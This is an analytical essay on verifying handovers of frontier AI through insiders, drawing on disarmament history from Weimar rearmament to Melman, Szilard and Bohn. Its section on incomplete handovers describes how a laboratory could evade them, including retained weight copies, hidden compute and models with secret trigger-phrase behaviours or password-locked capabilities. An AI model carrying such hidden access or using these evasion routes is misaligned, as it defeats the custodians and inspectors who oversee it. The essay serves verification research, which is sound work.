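# Verifying AI handovers through insiders: informants, interviews and the tracking of researchers

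## What it means to verify an AI handover through insiders

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks whether another is keeping to it. Arms control inspectors, for example, count missiles and put seals on nuclear material. Similar agreements about AI would mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a few companies develop. Such an agreement could require a handover, which is a transfer of control over frontier AI from one actor to another. A laboratory might hand its systems to its government, or several governments might hand theirs to an international body. Whoever holds control afterwards is the custodian.

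The custodian can examine what it has received, but it has no comparable way to examine what the other side has kept. Cameras, power meters and chip-tracking devices provide some evidence of this. People can provide further evidence, because somebody had to copy any hidden files or sign for any extra computers. An insider is anyone whose work gives them knowledge of what an organisation is really doing. Verification through insiders means collecting that knowledge systematically, an idea that disarmament writers worked out long before AI.

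There are few proposals for AI handovers, and most are brief. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) mention in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that nations might hand over advanced AI development to a joint international project and outlaw it everywhere else. The possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, include the transfer of finished models and a rule that states pursue the riskiest AI only in a single shared project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an allied project that could pass a trained model to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, and an international agency that could oversee the transfer.

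### What changes hands

The most obvious item is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The second item is that computing power, which consists of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Then there are the staff and their know-how, such as which training methods work, which ones failed at great expense, and how to keep a very large cluster of chips running for months.

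A custodian that received only the weights could run the model but might struggle to repair or improve it. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on building an open AI search system, likewise says that an organisation needs more than a model's weights to control it. Harack and colleagues trace AI back to data, algorithms and computing hardware, and observe that all three still depend on human labour. People take knowledge with them when they change employer. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats such moves as a cause of some of the industry's main shifts, and describes the network of people across the leading organisations as small and dense. In a handover, staff who move to the custodian would bring their know-how, but those who stay behind would keep theirs.

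A handover can be genuine without being complete. It is genuine if the custodian receives what the laboratory promised, such as the current weights rather than last year's, working computers, and staff who can operate them. It is complete if the laboratory keeps nothing that would let it continue its work. For a warhead, the two conditions are nearly the same, because the giver is left with one fewer. But weights are a file that can be copied, so a laboratory can deliver a perfect set and still keep its own.

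The custodian can largely settle whether a handover is genuine by running the model and comparing its behaviour with that of the laboratory's product. Completeness is harder to establish because it is a negative claim, that nothing has been held back. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but would find it very hard to show that no team in its territory is doing a particular kind of work. As partial remedies, they suggest that inspectors look for omissions in what the other side has declared, and that they track any input whose total quantity is known, because each unit they account for leaves less room for hidden activity. The second remedy suits chips but not weights, since there is no fixed total number of copies.

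### Four ways a handover can be incomplete

A hidden programme is AI work, computers or model copies that an actor keeps after declaring that it has given them up. It could take one or more of four forms.

The easiest way to evade a handover is to keep a copy of the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying leaves the original unchanged, and a drive in a safe uses no electricity and gives off no heat. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a given set of data, and this applies to weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using strong security to stop weights leaving a data centre, then monitoring the building closely. This helps only once the monitoring begins, and a laboratory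 about to hand over its models will usually have held them for months by then.

Undeclared computers are bulkier and easier to detect with instruments. Satellites can pick up the heat of a large data centre, and grid records may show its electricity use. But Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade both methods, including building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water and placing the data centre inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart conclude that tracking chips through the supply chain is more reliable than searching for secret sites.

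The computing power a hidden programme would need depends on its purpose. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, running an existing one takes far fewer, and research on better methods can begin with fewer still. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100s, a standard data-centre chip. He knows of no method for reliably finding every cluster of that size. He also notes that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scale, so anyone trying to advance frontier AI would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

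A laboratory could also hand everything over but keep hidden access, such as an administrator's password that nobody changed, a remote maintenance link, or a behaviour trained into the model that appears only when a user enters a certain phrase. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that the sender has secretly modified before delivery, and models with password-locked capabilities. The custodian may hold the object and still miss the flaw, because testing reveals only how a model behaves on the inputs that the testers thought to try. The people who put the flaw there are a better source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports the view of a person with experience of hardware manufacturing that a change to an existing chip's design would by default become known to many people in the manufacturing company, since it requires several layers of approval.

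Finally, a team may go on working in secret. Twenty researchers in a rented office look like any other office workers, and they can rent computing power under another company's name. Even if they kept no copy of their old model, they may know enough to build a new one. The team may also come to include AI systems. Scher expects these to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any international agreement takes effect, and describes them as trivially easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

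Most of these four are of little use alone. A copy of the weights is useless without computers to run it on, and a building full of chips is useless without a model or people able to train one. A hidden programme that mattered would therefore probably combine two or more of the four, and each addition would bring in more people. Baker and colleagues argue for relying on personnel because large groups find it difficult to collude without somebody disclosing or leaking the secret. They acknowledge that this approach is weaker against a violator who involves only a small group of vetted and closely watched people.

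### Four channels that use people

The body that receives reports, conducts interviews and checks compliance is the inspectorate. An insider who tells it, or any other outside authority, about a violation is an informant, whatever the motive. A whistleblower is an informant who reports wrongdoing in their own organisation, with or without legal protection. An inspectorate could draw on insiders through four channels:

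- **A right or duty to report.** The law either protects staff who go to the inspectorate or orders them to go.
- **Rewards.** The inspectorate pays for information that proves correct, or offers something else of value, such as asylum. The usual model is the programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, which by Scher's account pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects.
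- **Interviews.** Inspectors question current and departing staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview people at the facilities they visit.
- **Tracking of key staff.** The inspectorate keeps a record of where the most important researchers work and notices when they drop out of sight.

Baker and colleagues note that a whistleblower reveals a violation on purpose, while an interviewee may reveal one unintentionally, for instance by giving an account that conflicts with a colleague's. Tracking researchers does not depend on anyone saying anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that tracking may be feasible because the population is small. It estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the group critical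 to frontier development is probably in the hundreds.

A right to report and a reward are voluntary channels, because the insider decides whether to speak. A duty to report, an interview that staff cannot decline and a register of researchers are compulsory. The difference affects how far an inspectorate can rely on what it learns. People who volunteer information often risk their careers, which makes their reports somewhat more credible, although a large reward also attracts people with weak evidence. A lack of reports is much harder to interpret, because a laboratory with nothing to hide and a laboratory whose staff are loyal or frightened may both produce none.

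Compelled channels reach people who would never have come forward, and they give inspectors answers to compare. But Harack and colleagues point out that an obligation to tell the truth is not sufficient reason to believe an interviewee, and that the inspected party has considerable power over who is available for interview.

Voluntary reporting mainly burdens the person who speaks, while compelled measures burden everyone they cover, most of whom will have done nothing wrong. Scher regards whistleblower programmes as minimally invasive and hard to misuse, but warns that some of the other measures he lists could be used for political repression or excessive surveillance unless governments designed them very carefully.

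Some arrangements combine compulsory meetings with voluntary disclosure. Wasil and colleagues worry that a determined employer could physically or digitally block staff from contacting the authorities, so they suggest regular face-to-face meetings between employees and inspectors. If everyone has to attend, nobody attracts suspicion by going, and each person still chooses what to disclose.

Nearly all of this literature is about limits on AI development. Wasil and colleagues look at ways to detect unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. Scher and Thiergart cover three goals (locating computers, ruling out large training runs and confirming that test results are authentic), none of which is a handover. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would halt progress towards superintelligence. Harack and colleagues come closest, but their main worry about transfers is that the recipient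 will misuse what it gets, whereas the doubt in a handover is about what the giver has held back. Applying these proposals to handovers therefore often requires inferences that are not in the papers.

The inference is reasonable, with two adjustments. Insiders have years to notice prohibited research, because it has to continue to be worth anything, but one person can copy a set of weights in an afternoon, before any inspectorate exists. On the other hand, a handover gives inspectors a known organisation with a payroll to start from, while a worldwide halt requires them to look for violators whose existence they may not suspect.

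### An example: Larkfield

Larkfield is an invented laboratory with 2,000 staff. It has agreed to transfer its models and its two declared data centres to an international custodian, and to stop developing frontier AI. After the handover, 900 of its staff will work for the custodian, 800 will stay to run a business selling products built on the transferred models, and 300 will leave for other jobs.

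| Group at Larkfield | Staff | What they are placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and model engineers | 600 | Which models exist, how Larkfield trained them, whether colleagues are still training new ones |
| Computing infrastructure | 250 | Where the weights are stored and who has copied them |
| Security | 100 | Unusual file transfers and remote logins |
| Data-centre operations | 200 | Deliveries and removals of machines, use of electricity |
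| Finance, purchasing, legal and personnel | 250 | Payments for chips, leases, the terms on which people leave |
| Product, sales and support | 550 | Little directly, though some may notice a product that the declared models cannot explain |
| Directors and their offices | 50 | Whether anyone gave an order to keep something back |

Within the first group, 140 people understand frontier training well enough to lead it. The proportions are plausible, since Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 85 of them core, and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, 222 of them core. Ninety of Larkfield's 140 will go to the custodian, 20 will stay and 30 will leave.

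Suppose that Larkfield keeps a copy of its weights. Thirty people in computing infrastructure have the permissions to make one, but the secret could be confined to three people: a director who gives the order, one of those thirty, and someone in security who alters the log. An undeclared data centre would involve far more people, including buyers, lawyers and technicians. It would also involve electricians and chip suppliers, who are insiders even though Larkfield doesn't employ them. Many of these people would know only part of the secret. The electrician would know that a warehouse has an unusually large power supply, but not whose models run there. Larkfield's directors could deliberately divide the work so that each person knows only a part of it, which is called compartmentation.

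Hidden access would probably involve a handful of engineers who set up the remote link or trained the secret behaviour into the model. If a team continued its work, its members and whoever paid them would know, and their former colleagues might wonder where they had gone. If a dozen of the 30 departing specialists joined the same obscure company, a register of key staff could reveal it even if all twelve kept quiet.

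The inspectorate would find some of these people easier to reach than others. The 900 now work for the custodian and have the least to fear from Larkfield. The 800 still depend on Larkfield for their salaries. The 300 have scattered, some to countries that never signed the agreement.

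## The first proposals for citizen reporting, and the Weimar precedent, 1919 to 1961

The disarmament writers of the 1950s who wanted citizens to report treaty violations had an earlier example in the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, where some citizens had tried to do so. After Germany's defeat in the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited its army, the Reichswehr, to 100,000 men and prohibited an air force and paramilitary organisations. The Reichswehr soon began to evade these limits, sometimes with the knowledge of the Weimar governments and sometimes without it. Many Germans knew about the violations, and a few published what they knew.

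### Secret rearmament under the Versailles treaty

The victors set up an Inter-Allied Control Commission to oversee disarmament. According to TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*, 337 inspectors placed 7,000 factories under supervision, and the weapons destroyed included 33,384 cannons and 87,240 machine guns. It is hard to tell from these figures what Germany kept, and a custodian would face the same difficulty after an AI handover. German liaison officers warned sites of coming inspections, arms were secretly moved between depots, and one factory had 600 gun barrels behind false walls. A Reuters dispatch of June 1925, printed in the Auckland Star as *Arms in Germany*, reported the commission's complaint that Germany was obstructing it and secretly holding surplus war material.

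Seymour Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) describes one ingenious method, "floating inventories" of packaged weapons that travelled continually through the freight system so that there was no depot to find. Melman was an industrial engineer at Columbia University. His book includes a chapter on the Weimar case by Emil Julius Gumbel, a pacifist statistician who had helped to expose the rearmament at the time.

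The commission tried to use informants. *World War I Versailles Peace Treaty*, an amateur summary of Gumbel's chapter that is unreliable on dates, mentions cash bounties for information about illegal arms. It also describes how dock workers in Stettin became suspicious of three Soviet ships, insisted on seeing the cargo and found about 350,000 grenades meant for the Reichswehr. The dockers had no part in the conspiracy and were insiders only because the grenades had to pass through their port.

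Public opinion worked against the bounties. RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018) attributes the success of the evasion partly to widespread resentment of the treaty, and Melman writes that Germans commonly regarded any help to the Allied inspectors as betrayal. Support for the evasion extended into the civil service. Bergien's *The Consensus on Defense and Weimar Prussia's Civil Service* (2008) argues that historians long overlooked how widely people backed the illegal preparations, nationally and locally, and never properly asked why officials collaborated. Gumbel concluded that large-scale illegal arms production required the complicity of at least part of a government.

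### How the courts ranked loyalty above the treaty

A German who exposed the rearmament could face prosecution under two imperial-era laws. Section 92 of the criminal code punished the disclosure of secrets that had to be kept from other governments for the "good of the Reich", and an espionage act of 1914 covered military secrets more broadly. Tscheu's *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (2026) follows four trials of journalists under these laws.

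In the earliest case, in 1922, a special court in Munich sentenced Felix Fechenbach to five years for passing information about paramilitary organisations to the foreign press. The national prosecutor, Ludwig Ebermayer, took a much narrower view of the law that year. He thought reporting a forbidden arms depot did little harm to a government that was honestly trying to disarm, but prosecuting the person who reported it would suggest the government had something to hide.

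The supreme court, the Reichsgericht, went the other way in 1923. French and Belgian troops had just occupied the Ruhr, and the journalist Walter Oehme had written about army recruitment and a secret meeting on border defence. The court tried him behind closed doors and sentenced him to a year in prison. Its reasoning, as Tscheu reconstructs it, went roughly as follows:

1. The treaty bound the German state. It did not bind individual Germans, so it gave them no right to report breaches of it.
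2. German criminal law did bind them, and it protected the good of the Reich.
3. Revealing an unlawful state of affairs could damage that good, particularly in foreign relations. Illegality was therefore no defence.
4. The judge had to decide which interest deserved more protection, with advice from experts who would mostly be the government's own nominees.

The court held that a citizen's "highest commandment" was the good of his own state, and that it was not his place to look after the interests of other countries. Whether Oehme's reports were true affected only the length of the sentence. The government under suspicion could also choose the people who would advise on whether exposing it was a crime, which is the most damaging part for anyone hoping to rely on informants.

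About eighty soldiers drowned during an army exercise on the river Weser in 1925. Berthold Jacob wrote, on thin evidence, that many of them were illegal temporary volunteers, and in 1928 he and Friedrich Küster were tried for publishing the claim. The court found it false but still convicted both men, and blamed them for publishing before they had told the authorities. Their lawyers replied that the defence ministry never acted on such reports, and a later minister, Wilhelm Groener, acknowledged that in those years it had been unclear who should receive a complaint. Domestic law thus expected critics to complain internally when there was barely a channel for doing so, and the treaty gave them no protected way to report externally.

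In the most famous case, a March 1929 article by Walter Kreiser in the magazine *Die Weltbühne* accused the Reichswehr of building an illegal air force and working with the Soviet army. In 1931 the Reichsgericht sentenced Kreiser and his editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to eighteen months in prison. Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky, who later received the Nobel Peace Prize, went to prison in May 1932 and was freed by an amnesty that December. The *New York Evening Post* observed that the convictions had effectively confirmed the accusation, much as Ebermayer had warned nine years earlier.

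Historians have often cited these trials as proof that the Weimar judges were hostile to the republic. Tscheu disputes this. She finds that the court usually followed the foreign ministry, which worked quietly to have cases delayed or dropped, and that its rulings changed with official foreign policy. She also cites a count of only eleven convictions of journalists by the Reichsgericht, most of whom had communist ties. Sentences averaged eighteen months of fortress confinement, the mildest kind, and amnesties shortened many of them. Jacob said he was not worried about being prosecuted.

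This makes the legal threat to journalists look smaller than its reputation, but it is less reassuring about insiders. A clerk or soldier who gave the same facts to the commission had none of the editors, lawyers and parliamentary sympathisers that journalists had, and Tscheu notes that the courts punished other kinds of treason markedly more severely. Right-wing paramilitaries also murdered people they suspected of betraying arms caches, in what became known as the Feme murders. Gumbel wrote about the killings of the period in *Four Years of Political Murder*, which appears in the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *A Few Good Germans*.

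Despite all this, the secret came out repeatedly. Newspapers published extensive evidence, and a naval captain's clandestine research projects embarrassed the defence ministry before officials hushed the matter up, as the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair* recounts. According to Tscheu, the Allied governments knew about most of the violations by the mid-1920s and tolerated them to some extent. The German foreign ministry worried more about French and British voters than about their governments. More informants would not have been enough to stop the rearmament, because the Allies did not act on much of what they already knew.

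### Melman's case for inspection by the people

After 1945 the atomic bomb made inspection urgent again. The physicist Leo Szilard contributed an essay on the subject to *One World or None*, a collection by scientists published in 1946. According to Time's *World War III Preview*, he believed that international inspection could prevent the production of atomic bombs. In undated remarks to a discussion group, however, he doubted that "purely mechanical gadgets like inspection" could deal with the situation.

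The idea of adding citizens to the verification system took shape in the late 1950s, amid debates about banning nuclear tests. Bansak (2012) points out that the United Nations took up "general and complete disarmament" in 1959, and that governments would not enter such agreements on good faith alone. Melman's 1958 study covered inspection of aerial photographs, government budgets, radiation and missile parts, and he found gaps in most of these methods. For instance, photographs could not reveal a well-camouflaged missile, and the United States could hide appropriations of up to $100 million in its published budget.

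Melman thought people could help fill these gaps, because a serious violation would need so many of them. He assumed that a violator would want 200 to 400 large missiles, enough to devastate any large country. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to make, excluding its warhead and the cost of research. He valued an hour of labour, with overheads, at $5, which gives 400,000 hours per missile. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is 200 man-years, or 40,000 to 80,000 man-years for the whole force. He thought the violator would need to finish within about two years. On his figures, the work would therefore occupy some 20,000 to 40,000 people at any one time, any one of whom could defect and reveal that the effort existed.

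A simple calculation shows why citizen reporting seemed so promising. Suppose that everyone who knows about a violation has the same small probability *p* of reporting it, and that they decide independently. If *n* people know, the probability of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 40,000 people know and each has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting, that probability is about 98 per cent.

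Both assumptions are doubtful, though. Melman's 400,000 hours include the labour that went into raw materials, components and electricity, and a steelworker does not know that his steel will end up in a missile. Even people who work on the parts may not know what those parts are for. Melman noted that managers of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, used such compartmentation extensively, and that ordinary factories often do the same. If only one worker in a hundred understood the purpose, *n* would fall to 400 and the probability of a report to about 4 per cent.

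The independence assumption is weaker, and the best evidence against it is in the same book. Lieutenant Colonel Gershon Rivlin's chapter describes the Haganah, the Jewish underground army in Palestine under British rule. The Haganah ran a network of secret workshops, some with more than a hundred workers, and developed its methods over about twenty years. British forces searched roads, ports and whole neighbourhoods under curfew, yet found no more than one per cent of the illegal arms. Former operators told Melman that the leaders knew of no proven British agent inside the organisation. Many people had kept the secret because they shared a cause and would have regarded a defector as a traitor.

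Melman concluded from Palestine and Weimar that a clandestine programme needs committed people at its centre who will accept personal risk. It also needs a government, or something like one, and much of the population to shield them. Finally, it has to look normal to inspectors. One workshop operated inside a leather tannery that smelled so bad that the inspecting officers would not go in. He thought a programme that met these conditions could evade most inspection of factories and materials. He proposed what he called inspection by the people to remove the second of these conditions, by giving the population a reason to side with the inspectors.

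### A duty, a channel and protection

Under the proposal, the treaty would first explicitly oblige citizens to report violations to the international inspectorate. This would reverse the position in the Oehme case, where the treaty bound only the state and German law punished the person who spoke.

Governments would guarantee the inspectorate time on radio and television and space in newspapers so that people would know about the duty. Inspectors would present the treaty as protection against mutual extermination and a violation as a crime against humanity. They would also tell people what to look for, such as unusually precise gyroscopes, certain kinds of accident, or a university workshop making military components. This partly solves the problem of compartmentation, because a machinist who does not know what a part is for may still recognise it from a published description.

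Anyone who reported would automatically receive the inspectorate's protection. This could include temporary security where the person lived and help moving to another country. Melman also thought that cases might have to go to courts outside the national legal systems, but he left the design to lawyers.

He chose the post as the channel for reports. Inspectors would keep mailing test letters and parcels from all over the country to the inspectorate's published address in the capital. If any failed to arrive or showed signs of tampering, the inspectorate would know that somebody was interfering. To stop real reports without being detected, a censor would have to tell them apart from the test mail. Melman suggested using the chemistry of inks, papers and adhesives to design suitable envelopes.

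The test has a limitation that he did not discuss. It shows whether letters arrive, but a security service could copy down a sender's details, deliver every letter on time, including the decoys, and arrest the sender a month later. The channel therefore depended heavily on the protection offered to senders, which was the least developed part of the plan.

Melman also wanted the inspectorate to have unrestricted access to places and people, so that it could follow up volunteers' reports. He suggested sampling registers of technical staff and the alumni lists of technical schools to find out what people in crucial occupations were now doing. This was an early version of the tracking of key researchers in current AI proposals.

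### Evan's poll in six countries

Whether people would actually report their neighbours or their government to a foreign body was an open question. For Melman's study, the Columbia sociologist William Evan commissioned a poll in March 1958, which George Gallup's institute and its partners carried out in five countries and the newspaper *Yomiuri* in Japan. Interviewers asked respondents three things:

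- whether they favoured a worldwide organisation that would make sure, by regular inspections, that no nation made atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles
- whether, if it existed, they favoured "making it each person's duty to report" secret attempts to make such weapons
- whether they would themselves report to its local office if they knew that "someone in" their country "was attempting to secretly make forbidden weapons"

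| Country | Sample | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Evan had expected support to fall with each question, since each required a greater commitment from the respondent. It fell in four countries but rose in the United States. Some Americans volunteered that they opposed the inspection organisation because they did not trust the Russians to comply, but that a citizen ought to obey the law if it required reporting. This may explain the rise. A legal duty may therefore lead people to report even if they have no enthusiasm for the treaty.

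Scientists and engineers, who would be best placed to recognise a violation, were more willing to report one than everyone else, by 84 per cent to 69. But there were only 51 of them across all six countries, so the margin of error on their figure is about ten percentage points either way, assuming simple random sampling. The comparison also pools the countries, so if many of the 51 were American or Japanese, their willingness may partly reflect where they lived. In a separate check on 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, 84 per cent also said they would report a violation. Among 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation, 59 per cent said they would.

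Evan acknowledged that the samples outside Britain and the United States were small, that 43 per cent of the Japanese respondents were college graduates, and that the Indian sample contained 189 men and 61 women. The imbalance in the Indian sample matters because 69 per cent of the Indian men but only 44 per cent of the women said that they would report. The physicist Joseph Rotblat later wrote in *Societal Verification* (1993) that the poll showed no difference between the sexes, but this is true at most of Britain and the United States. The poll did not cover the Soviet Union or its allies.

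The poll's wording is a more serious weakness. "Someone" secretly making weapons could be a criminal gang, rebellious officers or a foreign agent, and reporting them would be loyal to one's own country. Yet Gumbel and Melman both considered government complicity the more dangerous case. Evan did not ask people whether they would report their own government, or mention that they might lose their job or go to prison for reporting. He recognised that his questions were new and hypothetical, and that weakly held opinions predict behaviour poorly. Melman allowed for this by assuming that only half of those who said yes would act, which he thought would still be massive support.

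That discount may be far too small, because the people who know about the violation would not be a random sample. A government that wanted to keep a secret would select people for their loyalty, as the Haganah did. If half the British public would report a hidden missile factory, its managers would try to recruit people who would not.

### The evasion teams

Melman also tested his system by asking three teams to find ways to evade it. The teams received the same instructions and worked independently, and none of their members were military men or government officials. One team studied secret production, another preparations made before inspection began, and the third evasion by a second-rank power.

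The teams concluded that producing complex weapons in secret would be very difficult, as Melman had expected. But Team B, which studied advance preparation, judged that a violator was most likely to succeed by hiding weapons while the disarmament agreement was still coming into force, and Melman agreed. The team's ideas included missiles in fixed positions under water. As few as six men could operate some of the systems it considered.

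This finding undermines the arithmetic behind inspection by the people. Thousands of workers would have built the missiles, but they would have done so legally, before the treaty, and would have nothing to report. The only secret would be where a few of the missiles had gone. If six people knew, and each had a one-in-ten chance of reporting it, the chance of any report would be only 47 per cent. A violator would choose people much less likely to report than that. Similarly, if a laboratory copied its model weights before a handover, very few people would know.

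Inspectors also could not easily work out what a stockpile should have contained. Two of Melman's contributors, Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein, tried to estimate the past output of a factory in the American Midwest from records of its inputs. The error could well be too large for a check on weapons stockpiles, and a small but steady diversion of finished products would have been hard to detect. Melman concluded that nobody had really solved the problem of verifying a declared stockpile. He suggested that early agreements might have to let states keep their caches and register them.

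He also replied that six men could launch missiles but could not conduct a military campaign without help from part of the population. He thought an "evasion mentality" would have to be fairly widespread before anyone could profit from a hidden weapon. This argument is more persuasive about conquest than about blackmail, because a blackmailing government would need only to reveal that the weapons existed.

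### Clark and Sohn's clause and Szilard's million dollars

In *World Peace Through World Law*, the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wrote citizen reporting into a proposed revision of the United Nations Charter, which included an inspection service for disarmament. As Rotblat quotes the draft, anyone with information about a violation "shall immediately report all such information" to the service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and giving asylum to them and their families. No nation could penalise, directly or indirectly, any person or organisation that supplied information.

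The ban on penalties went further than Melman's promise of protection because it bound the informant's own government. Convicting Ossietzky would have breached the treaty if he had taken his evidence to the inspectors. The word "indirectly" seems to cover an employer who dismisses an informant on a pretext. The ban would be hard to enforce. Barry Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, found it hard to imagine how anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informant's right to leave, against the will of a hostile government.

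Szilard was the most specific about rewards. In *On Disarmament*, a paper for the 1961 Pugwash meeting of scientists, Szilard (1961) imagined the US president addressing the nation on radio and television. The president would concede that violations might occur and attribute them to over-zealous subordinate agencies. He would tell Americans, especially scientists and engineers, that they had a patriotic duty to look for violations and report them. Anyone who disclosed a major violation would receive one million dollars, free of income tax, and could take the money abroad with his family to live "a life of leisure and luxury".

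The speech may matter more than the money, because by blaming subordinates in advance, the president would let informants feel that they were serving their government rather than betraying it. According to Rotblat, *The Voice of the Dolphins*, also from 1961, has another version in which the accused government would pay the award and could reclaim it if the information proved false.

Szilard himself saw two drawbacks. If nobody had hidden any bombs, people would search, find none and soon give up. The lack of reports would then prove nothing, because it could mean either that there were no bombs or that no one was looking. He also worried that the Soviet Union could not copy the scheme. Soviet citizens would find it hard to believe that a subordinate agency had acted against the government's orders, so they might not know how to interpret such a speech.

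He therefore proposed a game in which the American government would hide some bombs and rockets, giving each one to a committee of three to seven people. The committees could lie, cheat and make threats to keep their secret. They could tell citizens that the bomb had to stay hidden because other countries were cheating. Each member would receive an annual bonus equal to his salary for as long as the weapon stayed hidden, and citizens would earn a substantial reward for finding it.

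For every hidden bomb, the government would deposit a sealed, numbered envelope with the international control commission, describing where and how the committee had hidden it. It would also deposit similar envelopes containing blank paper, so that other countries could not learn the number of hidden bombs by counting envelopes. When a citizen found a bomb, the government would identify the matching envelope. If there was none, the bomb was a real violation. From time to time, other countries would open a random sample of perhaps fifty envelopes. The share containing descriptions would help them estimate how many bombs were still hidden. They could then use this estimate and the number of discoveries to work out how long a bomb was likely to stay hidden.

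The game addresses the weakness Team B had found, since it measures how well citizens detect weapons held by very small groups. It also keeps people searching, because there is always something to find. Szilard argued that if game bombs rarely stayed hidden for more than two years, no agency would risk hiding a real one, because it could hide a real bomb no better than a game bomb.

That last step is questionable. A cheating government could reserve its most trusted people and best hiding places for the real bombs and use its second-best for the game. Citizens might also be less willing to report a real bomb, since doing so may bring down the treaty and disgrace the country, whereas exposing a game bomb wins a prize and harms nobody. Even so, Szilard had identified a way to tell whether silence meant compliance, which the other proposals lacked.

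He proposed going further once disarmament was nearly complete, by letting foreign governments employ American citizens as plainclothes inspectors with immunity from arrest. To guard against subversion, the control commission would disclose the names of a few randomly chosen inspectors each year, and the FBI would watch what they did. Meanwhile, Lewis Bohn was working on direct questioning of officials and others who would know of a violation. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes this approach as looking for violations in people instead of places.

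### Whether it could work in the Soviet Union

All these schemes were meant to reassure the West about the Soviet Union, where, as Melman himself acknowledged, they seemed least likely to work. Citizen reporting requires that people can hold their own political opinions and dissent without fear of serious reprisal, and on the available evidence Soviet citizens could do so only to a rather limited degree, if at all. Soviet workers had no independent organisations, and the state had long taught people to keep information secret. Unless this changed, Melman wrote, inspection there would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectorate. He had some hope that repeated invitations to cooperate might in time help create a climate in which people did.

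Szilard raised the question with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on 5 October 1960. They discussed whether the Soviet Union would create conditions in which America could rely on Soviet citizens, especially scientists and engineers, to report secret violations to an international commission. After this meeting and further private talks in Moscow that December, Szilard was convinced that the Soviet Union would seriously consider the possibility. This was his own impression of private conversations, not a Soviet commitment.

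Szilard also distinguished the Soviet government's willingness to create such conditions from its ability to do so. He had reached no final conclusion about its ability, though he thought further study would probably lead to a favourable one. He had good reason to hesitate, because a government that has punished disclosure for decades can change its law in a day, but its citizens still have to decide whether the invitation to report is genuine or a way of finding out who is disloyal.

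## Questioning the people who would know: Lewis Bohn's proposal and the lie detector

Citizen reporting depends on somebody deciding to come forward, which was a lot to expect in the Soviet Union. Lewis Bohn proposed that inspectors instead seek out and question the people most likely to know about a violation. He set out the idea in a January 1956 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, and developed it in papers of 1960 and 1961. He first called it psychological inspection and later knowledge detection.

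The physicist Bernard Feld, writing in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), credited Bohn with the first systematic appraisal of inspection methods that work through people. Feld thought these methods deserved study because physical inspection and record checks both left two serious gaps. A state could hide weapons before an agreement began, and it could continue research that might lead to a breakthrough. An AI laboratory that copies its model weights before a handover, or keeps a small research team at work afterwards, would exploit the same gaps.

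### How knowledge detection would work

Orlansky (1964), in *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability*, described the method for the US Defense Department. It has four steps:

1. The inspectorate identifies people whose posts would give them knowledge of restricted activities, such as leading scientists, military officers and political figures.
2. The treaty entitles it to question some proportion of them regularly, probably chosen at random.
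3. A lie detector records their bodily responses as they answer.
4. If the results suggest a violation, inspectors visit the place or activity concerned.

Inspectors would therefore learn from the interviews where to look, instead of having to travel all over the Soviet Union. Orlansky thought they could make fewer physical inspections without losing confidence in the result. Bohn's supporters wanted the method to supplement physical inspection, not replace it.

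The first step, identifying the people to question, is difficult. Orlansky believed that most of them could be identified, but Feld pointed out that some specialists go straight from university into secret laboratories, so others in their field never hear of them. Feld thought inspectors might need complete records of advanced students and a way to trace them afterwards.

Questioning a random sample of people protects informants better than questioning a list of suspects. If inspectors question a scientist and raid a warehouse the next day, her government can guess who talked, but guessing is much harder if they have questioned two hundred people that month. Feld raised the related question of whether an inspectorate should tell evaders that it has found them out or keep this secret.

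Suppose *k* people know about a violation, inspectors question a fraction *f* of the relevant population each year, and a person who knows gives it away under questioning with probability *s*. The chance of at least one lead in a year is roughly 1 − (1 − *fs*)^*k*. If ten people know, inspectors question a fifth of the population, and half of those who know would give it away if questioned, the chance is about 65 per cent. Over three years it rises to 96 per cent, if the rounds are independent. If only three people know, the chance in a single year is 27 per cent.

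Orlansky argued that the lie detector's accuracy mattered mainly because it determined how many people inspectors would have to question. The formula partly supports this. If *s* falls by half, doubling *f* restores the original chance. But *f* can't exceed one, and if the people who know have learned to reveal nothing, *s* is close to zero and even questioning everybody won't help.

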